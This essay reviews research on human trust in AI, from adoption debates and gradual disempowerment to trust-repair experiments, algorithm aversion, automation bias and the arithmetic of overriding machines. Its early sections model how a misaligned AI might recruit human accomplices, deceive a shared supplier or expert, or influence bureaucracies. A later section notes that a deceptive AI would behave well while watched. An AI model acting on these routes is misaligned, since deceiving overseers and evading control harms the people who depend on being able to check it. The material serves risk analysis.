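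The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance very fast, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many of these people started using AI without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armies, and mentions contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI developers.

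These figures show that people can easily get around a cautious institution, but they are little evidence of how much control anyone has given up. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sides could be right about that period, since many people can use AI while each uses it only a little. An AI's power depends more on whether people let it move money or give orders without approval.

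### How many people would have to refuse

For some purposes, an AI might need only one willing person or company. Suppose it asks 500 of them for something useful, such as a rented server, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 99.3%.

In practice they would not decide independently. A law might forbid all of them to help, news of an accident might reach them all in the same week, and a supplier of computing power might cut off every customer who broke its rules. A simple way to model this is to divide the 500 into groups whose members always make the same choice, keeping each member's chance of agreeing at 1%.

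| How the 500 decide | Chance that at least 1 agrees | Chance that at least 10 agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| In 50 groups of 10 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| In 20 groups of 25 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| In 5 groups of 100 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| All together | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 99.3% depends heavily on the 500 deciding independently. If they form five groups that each decide together, the AI will probably find nobody. But the right-hand column shows that shared decisions can also help the AI. An AI that needs ten helpers would probably fail if everyone decided separately, because on average only five would agree. With groups of ten, it has a 39.5% chance, since it needs to win over only one group. If many companies rely on the same supplier or believe the same expert, an AI that deceives the supplier or expert may win over all of them at once.

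If the AI needs only one helper, a measure that can stop everyone at once therefore reduces the risk more than one that works on each person separately. Suppose a law has a 90% chance of stopping all 500 people and otherwise has no effect. It would cut the AI's chance of finding a helper from 99.3% to 9.9%. Warnings that made each person a tenth as likely to agree, but left them to decide independently, would cut it only to 39.4%.

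Such a measure may be hard to keep in place, however. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) note that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and they think that adversaries, especially states, can match the leading systems within months. They prefer to spread defences across society so that nothing depends on a single chokepoint. They also grant that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. They are writing about people who misuse AI, but a misaligned AI with a single human accomplice could presumably skip that process too.

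One accomplice can offer only limited help, though. He could rent a server or sign for a parcel, but he couldn't give the AI the right to own land or make a court enforce its contracts. The 500-person example applies best to an AI trying to do damage or escape, and much less well to one trying to hold lasting power in a society that rejects it.

The 1% is also not fixed, because an AI could try to change people's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical 2026 blog post, counts their views on persuasion among the predictions that have proved false or soon will.

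### AIs that work with other AIs

Distrust also matters less if an AI can get what it needs from other AIs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, but says they make up for this by hiring clever people. An AI could hire people and other AIs. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and that AI labour may be too fast and complex for people to oversee.

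An AI that ran a company would need fewer people to trust it personally. Customers buy from firms without knowing who makes the decisions, because they can see the price and can sue if the goods are faulty. But the company would need a registration, a bank account and courts willing to hear its claims. People could refuse all of these, and a government that refused would be deciding for millions of customers at once. However, a willing human director could get around a refusal by signing the papers while the AI ran the business.

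AIs might also distrust each other. Two systems with different goals would each have to consider whether the other was only pretending to cooperate, as a human employer would with an AI. Copies of the same system might trust each other more, since they would start with the same goals. People may therefore keep more influence in an economy of many rival AIs than in one where copies of a single model do most of the work.

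Narayanan and Kapoor think people will stay ahead by using AI themselves. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is nearly true by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the humans who use it. According to the post, human players working with chess programs were once stronger than programs alone, but since about 2013 the human has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to the speed of computers, which they think is irrelevant in most fields. If they are wrong about other fields, humans working with AI could still overrule it but would rarely know when to.

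Critics also doubt that controls would keep working as systems improve. The AI Futures Project considers controls valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time. For more capable systems, it draws a comparison with the CIA, which presumably has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this mostly fails to address their argument. They say many of the limits on an AI's power are external, so the AI could not remove them by improving its own design.

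They are right that a better algorithm does not come with a banking licence, but the officials who grant licences respond to lobbying and bribes. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies with superintelligent systems to use them to influence bureaucracies. So the disagreement is largely about whether the people who maintain the external limits could resist pressure from a very capable system or from those who profit from it.

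### When it costs too much to stop

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way for people to lose control even if no AI schemes against them. They argue that economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, a strike or a mutiny would do little harm to those in charge.

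They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Some obvious remedies might make matters worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on it for money, but it would no longer need their taxes.

Individuals would also find it harder to opt out. If most culture and social life passed through AI systems, anyone who avoided them would lose contact with other people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system. The expectation of automation could speed up this dependence, because people will not spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon make worthless, and employers will not pay to train them. When someone later wants to switch the machine off, there may be nobody left who can do its job.

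Suppose an employer applying the hiring rule has dismissed the human staff, and switching off the AI would now cost 500 instead of bringing in 100. With the other numbers unchanged, the employer does better to keep the AI as long as the probability of misalignment is below 56.5%. An employer who cared only about the average result could therefore be right to leave the AI running even while believing it was more likely than not to be misaligned. An employer who had kept some trained staff would have a better alternative, and so could switch the AI off at a much lower probability of misalignment.

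*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress while humans lose power. People who lose their wages buy less, and they may riot or vote for parties that promise to ban AI, any of which could slow that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI-run companies could lobby against a ban and that AI could help a state put down unrest. How quickly people lose their jobs may matter a great deal, since sudden losses give them a reason to act while the economy still needs their work.

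Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into jobs supervising AI and telling it what to do. They take inequality and the concentration of power seriously but think them unlikely to threaten human survival. The steady labour share shows that the decline had not begun in the data Kulveit and colleagues used. Those data can't show whether a decline would stop once it started, because no earlier technology could do nearly all human work.

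### Compliance, reluctant reliance and resistance

Debates about whether people would "accept" advanced AI often conflate willing compliance, reluctant reliance and active resistance. People comply willingly when they do what an AI asks because they trust it. They rely on it reluctantly when they distrust it but find the alternatives worse. They resist when they make sacrifices to keep it from gaining influence, for example by striking or supporting a ban. Someone could do more than one at once, for example by using an AI at work and voting to restrict it.

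Figures on how many people use AI don't distinguish willing compliance from reluctant reliance. A better test would make refusal easy. For example, a hospital whose AI asks doctors to change a patient's dose could offer them a prompt second opinion from a specialist at no extra cost. If most doctors made the change without asking for the second opinion, and said they trusted the AI, that would be good evidence of willing compliance. If they had been following the AI only because specialists were scarce, many would ask for the second opinion.

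If people across a whole economy were relying on AI reluctantly, use would rise while trust stayed low or fell. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Those figures would measure how much people had handed over, and surveys could measure how they felt about it. A sharp fall in use after competitors agreed to stop together would be stronger evidence of reluctance, because it would suggest that they had kept using AI for fear of losing.

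A misaligned AI could do as much damage with access people granted reluctantly as with access they gave willingly. Reluctant users might still be safer if they checked its work more often and kept a way to manage without it.

Not using an AI is poor evidence of resistance, because people may lack the money or have no need for it. Stronger evidence would be people turning down an AI that was cheap and useful to them, or a government banning a profitable system and keeping the ban after a rival country adopted it. A government that lifted the ban in response would have moved from resistance to reluctant reliance, possibly without trusting the system any more than before.

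## Experiments on how trust is gained, lost and repaired

Whether people would keep refusing a capable AI depends partly on how its behavior affects their trust. Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have studied this by having people work with a machine, making it fail, and repeatedly asking them how much they trust it.

### The pasteurisation plant

The classic experiments used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurization plant. Participants supervised the plant over many trials and could either leave its controls on automatic or set them by hand. In Muir and Moray's 1996 version, the pumps differed in how well they worked and how accurately their displays showed what they were doing. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and ran the plant by hand when they distrusted it. They also checked the automation less as their trust in it increased.

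In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant to follow trust as it changed over time. Their faults made a control deliver something other than what the operator had asked for. With a fault of 35%, for example, a control set to 14 would deliver about 9 or 19. The faults came in four sizes, averaging 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. Participants rated their trust, and the two researchers fitted an equation to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restate it because they wanted to predict how much work a pilot would hand over to automation:

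T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, and t counts trials. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (for 15%) to 4 (for 35%), or 0 if there is none. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The 0.570 means a bit more than half of any rise or fall in trust carries over to the next trial.

Suppose the largest fault occurs and performance somehow stays the same. By the equation, trust would differ from what it would have been without the fault by these amounts:

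| Trial | Fault in trial 1 only | Fault in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.96 | −2.96 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −3.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −3.75 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −3.91 |

Most of the trust lost to a single fault therefore returns in the next trial, and the rest takes several more. If the fault continues, trust falls by less each trial until the total loss levels off at about 4.1 points. Real faults would usually reduce trust by more than this because they also lower performance. Raeth and Reising report that adding faults and performance from two or three trials earlier did not improve the equation's fit.

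The equation summarizes one set of data and gives impossible answers outside the range of that data. For a plant that always ran perfectly, it predicts that trust would settle at 11.4 out of 10. The fault codes are only ranks, so the equation treats a change from 15% to 20% as equal to one from 20% to 30%.

Some of the original findings have not replicated well. Muir and Moray concluded that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and finally on its predictability. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant and tested 12 male students on it. Dependability was generally the best predictor of their trust throughout. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the published version of this work as a failed replication, in the entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human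 intervention*. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, called for further replication attempts.

The basic pattern still held in Jieun Lee's experiments. Trust grew as people used the machine, and trust lost after a fault came back once the machine ran without errors.

### Confidence in one's own skill

Participants' use of the automatic controllers depended partly on their self-confidence as well as their trust. For his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) also asked participants how confident they were about running the plant by hand. Trust and self-confidence, plus an allowance for each person's general leaning, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used three automatic controllers. These leanings matched people's general attitudes to automation.

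This matters when a machine outperforms its users. Suppose a doctor rightly believes that a model diagnoses 67% of cases correctly, but thinks she gets 80% right when she really gets 55%. She would overrule the model when she should often defer to it, even though her trust in it is calibrated. A questionnaire about her trust in the model would not reveal her overconfidence in herself.

*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) found that very few of the plant's operators switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult. The others carried on by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure, although automatic control was the better option. When faults hit the automatic controls instead, people did switch to manual. The two cases are not quite comparable, because those faults made automatic control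 impossible.

In one of the process-control experiments in *The dynamics of trust*, participants gave more work to a partner they trusted more, whether the partner was a person or a machine. The link between trust and delegation was weaker for human partners, so losing trust in a machine may reduce delegation more than losing trust in a person.

### What predicts trust in robots

Single experiments can show that faults reduce trust, but a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is better for comparing the effect of faults with other influences. Hancock and colleagues (2021) conducted one on trust in robots. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) gives their results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

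| Influence on trust | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robot: performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| Robot: other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Person: ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Person: characteristics, such as a tendency to trust | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Setting: team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Setting: task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

(Kalluri gives the total as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The study counts for the six categories add up to 142, so the larger figure may count some studies more than once.)

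Performance is the strongest predictor of trust, which is good evidence that machines earn trust through ability. A robot's other attributes are a close second. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variation in trust associated with that factor, which is about 36% for performance and about 3% for the task.

None of the six categories covers whether the robot's goals match the person's interests, which is understandable because hardly anyone would suspect a delivery robot of having its own goals. Kalluri interprets benevolence in robots as warmth and friendly communication, but a misaligned AI could be warm and friendly too. The 0.60 therefore measures how much performance matters when the machine's goals are not in doubt, and performance may matter less when people doubt them.

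### When failures count for more than successes

People often say that trust is lost faster than it is built. If they are right, a machine that fails only occasionally could end up with much less trust than its record deserves.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Trust runs from 0 to 1. Each success closes 5% of the gap between current trust and full trust, and each failure removes 30% of current trust. For a system that succeeds 95% of the time, trust T settles where the average gain equals the average loss:

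0.95 × 0.05 × (1 − T) = 0.05 × 0.30 × T

This gives T = 0.76. A failure then cuts trust to 0.53, and it takes about 13 successes in a row to get back to 0.76.

The level at which trust settles depends on how heavily failures count:

| Reliability | A failure removes 30% | A failure removes 7.5% | A failure removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
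| 99% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the right-hand column, successes and failures carry equal weight, so average trust matches the system's reliability. In the middle column, failures count 1.5 times as much as successes, roughly the ratio Kalluri attributes to Hancock and colleagues, and people would trust a reliable system only slightly too little. With the 30% penalty they would trust it far too little, but a more reliable system would still earn more trust.

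The number of successes needed for recovery does not depend on the size of the penalty. If a failure removed only 5% of trust, it would still take about 13 successes to return to the usual level, because a milder penalty also raises that level. Measuring only recovery time would therefore show how fast people learn from successes, but not whether failures affect trust more than successes do.

Victor Riley, who studied pilots, suggested that a pilot who can do a task by hand will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers. Raeth and Reising, who quote him, say his data support this. They also describe an experiment of his in which danger made no difference to trust until the automation had failed twice.

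Two driving-simulator experiments published in 2019 suggest the opposite. In one, 31 people sat in a car that overtook other vehicles by itself while they played Tetris on a tablet. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each manoeuvre. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust dropped from 5.69 to 5.06. After one more successful manoeuvre it rose to 5.74, and by the end it was no lower than in the group that saw no malfunction.

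Trust also recovered faster than it had first grown. These participants' trust had taken three manoeuvres to rise from 5.04 to 5.69, and after the failure it rose by slightly more than that in one. The rule in the illustration can't produce this, because it doesn't take into account how much people trusted the machine before the failure. Perhaps people who have seen a machine work well treat a brief failure as an exception.

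The same drivers also experienced takeover requests, in which the car reached a limit of its design and asked the driver to take control. After one request early in the drive, average trust fell from 5.52 to 5.28 and then returned to 5.52. After another at the end, it fell from 5.86 to 5.47, and then to 5.27 even though the car was driving itself again. It isn't clear whether the repetition caused this. The last questionnaire was longer than the one before the request, and nobody measured trust again afterwards.

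Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, and the malfunction was mild, since the car signalled, slowed down and stopped safely. Jieun Lee concluded that people care more about whether a failure involves a critical risk than about its type. Quick recovery of trust may therefore be typical of failures with minor consequences.

In a computer simulation by Kalluri, trust did not fall faster than it rose over a whole run, even when each failure changed the simulated people's trust more than each success did, because repairs kept working. But a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. In this one, the least reliable robot ended up the most trusted, which is a reason to hesitate before applying the results to real people.

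### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Trust repair is an attempt to restore trust after a failure. Suppose a robot brings a builder the wrong bricks. It could apologise, deny that it was at fault, explain that its camera confused two labels, or promise to do better next time. Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested all four strategies. According to Kalluri, none of them fully restored people's view of a robot's trustworthiness after three trust violations.

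In later work, Esterwood and Robert found that the best strategy for repairing trust depended on what people thought the robot was capable of. Apologies worked better on people who thought it could feel emotion, presumably because an apology means little to someone who doesn't believe the robot can feel sorry. Explanations worked better on people who thought it had intentions.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a four-legged robot could regain the trust of 30 people by apologising for its failures. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. After the apology, participants regained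 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task.

Most of the recovery was in how participants rated the robot's communication, and their view of its competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, because an apology does not improve the robot's ability to count bricks. If an apology fully restored trust in a robot that was going to fail again, people's trust would match its reliability less well than before.

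An explanation can improve calibration if it tells people when the machine is likely to fail. Before the main drive in the second driving experiment, some of the 47 participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors, and they practised with a malfunction. When the car later malfunctioned, their average trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, compared with a fall from 5.60 to 5.13 among drivers who had received no explanation. The warning did not noticeably reduce trust at the start either. Each group had only 11 to 13 people, but the result suggests that developers lose little trust by admitting a system's limits early.

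An AI might also repair trust in somebody else. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule in a simulated chat with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, and then either the adviser found the mistake by checking a rule book or an AI caught it. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule.

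The mistake still damaged trust in the adviser. When no AI was involved, participants rated an adviser who made no mistake 85 out of 100 for trustworthiness and one who made a mistake 64. When the adviser asked an AI to check the schedule, the figures were 83 and 67. The loss looked smaller with an AI involved, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

People who had watched the AI correct an expert's mistake did not trust it measurably more than people who had watched it find nothing wrong. This casts some doubt on the idea that an AI can earn trust simply by outdoing humans. However, the AI was always right and each participant saw it in only one session, so they had little to base a judgement on. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human they deal with responsible for the outcome. If so, patients may give an AI that assists their doctor little credit for good diagnoses,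 no matter how many it supplied.

### From faults to deceit

None of these machines deceived anyone. Some of the results may still apply to an AI that people suspect of deceit, but there are good reasons to expect differences.

Good performance after a fault is evidence that the fault has gone. Suppose a hospital's AI gets a test result wrong, and the staff think there is a 50% chance of a remaining fault that would make one result in five wrong. After 13 correct results, that chance falls to about 5%. The same 13 results would do little to rule out deliberate misreporting, because a deceptive AI would have reason to behave well while people were watching. Letting trust recover as quickly as it did in the driving simulator would therefore be reasonable after a fault, but dangerous if the AI had been deceiving people.

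Trust repair would probably change too. An apology or a promise does little when people doubt the speaker's sincerity. An explanation might work better if people could check it against the system's records. An honest AI wrongly suspected of deception would have difficulty clearing itself with a denial, because a deceptive AI could say the same thing.

People seem to distinguish incompetence from dishonesty, but not very sharply. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants also rated the adviser on several qualities from 1 to 7. Where no AI was involved, a mistake lowered the adviser's score for expertise from 6.38 to 5.37. It also lowered the score for integrity, which covered honesty and fairness, from 6.08 to 5.52, even though the adviser had only overlooked something. Whether discovering a lie would also make an adviser seem less competent is a separate question, and a well-executed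 deception might even make an AI look more capable.

Researchers could compare faults with deceit by giving two groups the same wrong answer, with the same consequences. One group would learn that the assistant had misread the data, and the other that it had found the right answer and hidden it. Both assistants would then work perfectly. If trust returned equally fast in both groups, the results from milk plants and simulated cars would probably apply to deceit too. The researchers would need to ask participants separately about the assistant's performance and its purpose, because participants might think the deceptive assistant was more capable and still refuse to give it anything important to do.

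## Experiments on relying too much or too little

People can trust a machine about the right amount and still use it badly. A doctor, for example, might overrule a good model because she overrates her own diagnoses. Researchers have studied under-reliance mainly with forecasting tasks and over-reliance mainly with simulated cockpits.

### Dropping a better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants, on when people give up on an algorithm. In three, participants used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the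 same facts.

In four of the experiments, some participants first saw how the model's forecasts compared with the actual outcomes, some saw how a human's compared, some saw both and some saw neither. All of them then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their cash bonus. The human was usually the participant, but in one experiment it was a stranger.

The model consistently forecast more accurately than people, whose average error was 15–29% larger in forecasts about students and 90–97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Poor performance by the model does not explain this, since 83% of those who saw both the model and a person forecast saw the model do better.

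In the larger airline experiment, participants also guessed how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right.

| | Model | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses by people who had seen neither perform | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Guesses by people who had seen both perform | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual number | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Seeing the forecasts helped people estimate the model's accuracy but led them to make worse choices. They still expected the model to be exactly right nearly twice as often as they themselves would be. But most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, so the model had to seem clearly better for them to choose it.

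"Aversion" may be too strong a word for this. Among people in that experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it perform still chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later suggested another explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they found that people become less sensitive to further error as it grows, so they will risk very bad forecasts for a chance of very good ones. Suppose an algorithm is always off by 10, while a human is exactly right half the time and off by 24 the other half. The human's average error is larger, at 12. But if annoyance grows with the square root of the error, the algorithm causes 3.16 units of annoyance and the human only 2.45 on average. This may explain some choices, but it fits the airline experiment poorly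 because people there expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice

People who have not seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice to advice from people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had participants estimate a number, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. Everyone doing the same task got equally good advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's estimates.

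The experimenters measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is then advised that he weighs 163, and settles on 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50%. The averages were as follows.

| Task | Advice from an algorithm | Advice from people |
|---|---|---|
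| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 37% | 21% |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking task. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's.

The two sets of findings are compatible. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task under that condition, and 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's forecast, but only 66% chose it over their own. People seem to trust algorithms at first, though they slightly overrate their own judgment, and to trust an algorithm less once they see it err.

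Expertise also affects how much people rely on advice. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. The comparison covers only three forecasts, so the loss of accuracy might not generalize.

People can prefer an algorithm to human advice and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, the human advice came from one random person and the algorithm's advice came from 314 people. The best policy would have been to give the person's advice a weight of 50% and the algorithm's 100%. Participants gave the person's advice 24% and the algorithm's 34%, so they underweighted the algorithm by much more.

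These results also suggest that people could keep thinking well of a machine because they cannot recognise its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see, such as one working out of sight in a doctor's office. If so, people might be less averse to an AI whose work nobody can judge than to a weather forecast, which anyone can check.

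### A little control over the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. Their 288 participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test, knowing that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants who could change the forecasts also made smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than those who could not.

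In a second experiment with 816 people, how much control participants had hardly mattered, as long as they had some. When they could not adjust the model's forecasts, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

This finding is useful to a company whose staff reject a good forecasting tool, but it is less reassuring as a safeguard. An adjustment of 2 percentiles barely corrects a forecast that is wrong by 40, yet nearly as many people accepted the forecasts when they could adjust them by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. Someone who wanted people to accept an untrustworthy system could give them a control that made them feel in charge but changed very little.

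### Complacency and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Complacency is a related problem in which people stop checking a machine that has been working well and don't notice when it fails.

The classic demonstration of complacency is a 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, those in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures than those in the other group. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, regardless of the system's reliability.

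In this experiment, people therefore became complacent only when they had other tasks. This is not very reassuring, because people usually adopt automation so that they can do other things. Consistent automation may also give people less reason to keep checking it. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley later listed workload and the automation's consistency among the influences on monitoring.

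Knowing more about AI seems to help people avoid relying on it too much or too little, but perhaps only after a certain point. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The task's difficulty and the adviser's described competence also affected how much people relied on the advice.

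Knowledge of AI is different from expertise in the task, so this result doesn't conflict with the security professionals' stubbornness. An experienced radiologist who has barely used AI might ignore good advice about a scan, while a junior colleague who has read a little about AI might accept bad advice.

### People and AI together

If people corrected a machine's mistakes and accepted its correct answers, the two together would do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested whether they do in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

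The average includes both tasks where humans alone were better than the AI and adding the AI improved results, and tasks where the AI was better and adding humans made results worse. Combinations of humans and AI also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text.

The better of the two is a demanding standard for comparison, since a hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or its software will do better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used weaker systems than today's. But stronger systems should make the problem worse, for a simple arithmetic reason, unless people have also become better at telling when an AI is wrong.

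### When overriding a machine helps

Consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Overriding the machine reverses its answer, so it corrects a wrong answer and spoils a right one. Let a be the machine's accuracy, w the share of its wrong answers that people override, and c the share of its correct answers that they override. Accuracy after the overrides is

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)w.

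This is higher than a only if (1 − a)w is greater than ac, which means that

w / c > a / (1 − a).

If a machine is right 90% of the time, people improve on its accuracy only if they are more than 9 times as likely to override an error as a correct answer. If it is right 99% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. The last column below shows how rarely they would have to override correct answers if they caught half of the errors.

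| Machine's accuracy | Ratio to exceed | Highest affordable c if w is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.51% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% |

Suppose a reviewer overrides half of a machine's errors and 5% of its correct answers. If the machine is 90% accurate, then out of 1,000 answers she corrects 50 and spoils 45, which raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If she reviews a 99% accurate machine with the same skill, she corrects 5 and spoils about 50, and accuracy falls from 99% to 94.6%. It falls because the better machine makes so few errors that most of her objections are mistaken.

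People can help a machine that is more accurate than they are if they object only when they have unusually good evidence. Suppose a doctor is sure of her answer in one case out of ten, whether or not the machine is right, and is correct in 97% of those cases. If she overrides the machine only when she is sure, she raises the accuracy of a 90% accurate machine to 90.7%, but lowers that of a 99% accurate machine to 98.8%.

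Questions with several possible answers are harder, because a person may replace one wrong answer with another. If only half of her replacements for wrong answers are right, the required ratio doubles, to 18 for a machine that is 90% accurate and 198 for one that is 99% accurate.

However, the formula counts all mistakes as equally bad. If letting a machine's error through does 20 times as much harm as overriding a correct answer, the required ratio at 99% falls from 99 to about 5. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy may therefore be worth having if she stops the occasional disaster. This often applies when an AI agent asks to delete files or transfer money, since a needless delay usually does much less harm than a bad transfer.

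The same arithmetic explains why people stop listening to warnings. Among 1,000 answers from the 99% machine, the reviewer who catches half of the errors raises about 55 objections, and only 5 of them are right. An automatic alarm with the same record would be wrong about ten out of every eleven times it sounded. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much under-use of automation to such false alarms, which arise when designers neglect how rare the condition they want to detect is. Operators who ignore such an alarm are usually right to do so, but they will also ignore it when the problem is real.

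### Confidence, explanations and disclosed limitations

A change to an AI system's design is useful here only if it helps people tell the system's errors from its correct answers. Making people trust all of its answers more, or all of them less, moves w and c in the same direction and may not change their ratio.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested 308 people for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). When the model explained its answers, participants relied more on both correct and incorrect ones. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Inconsistencies presumably help because people can spot them without knowing the answer.

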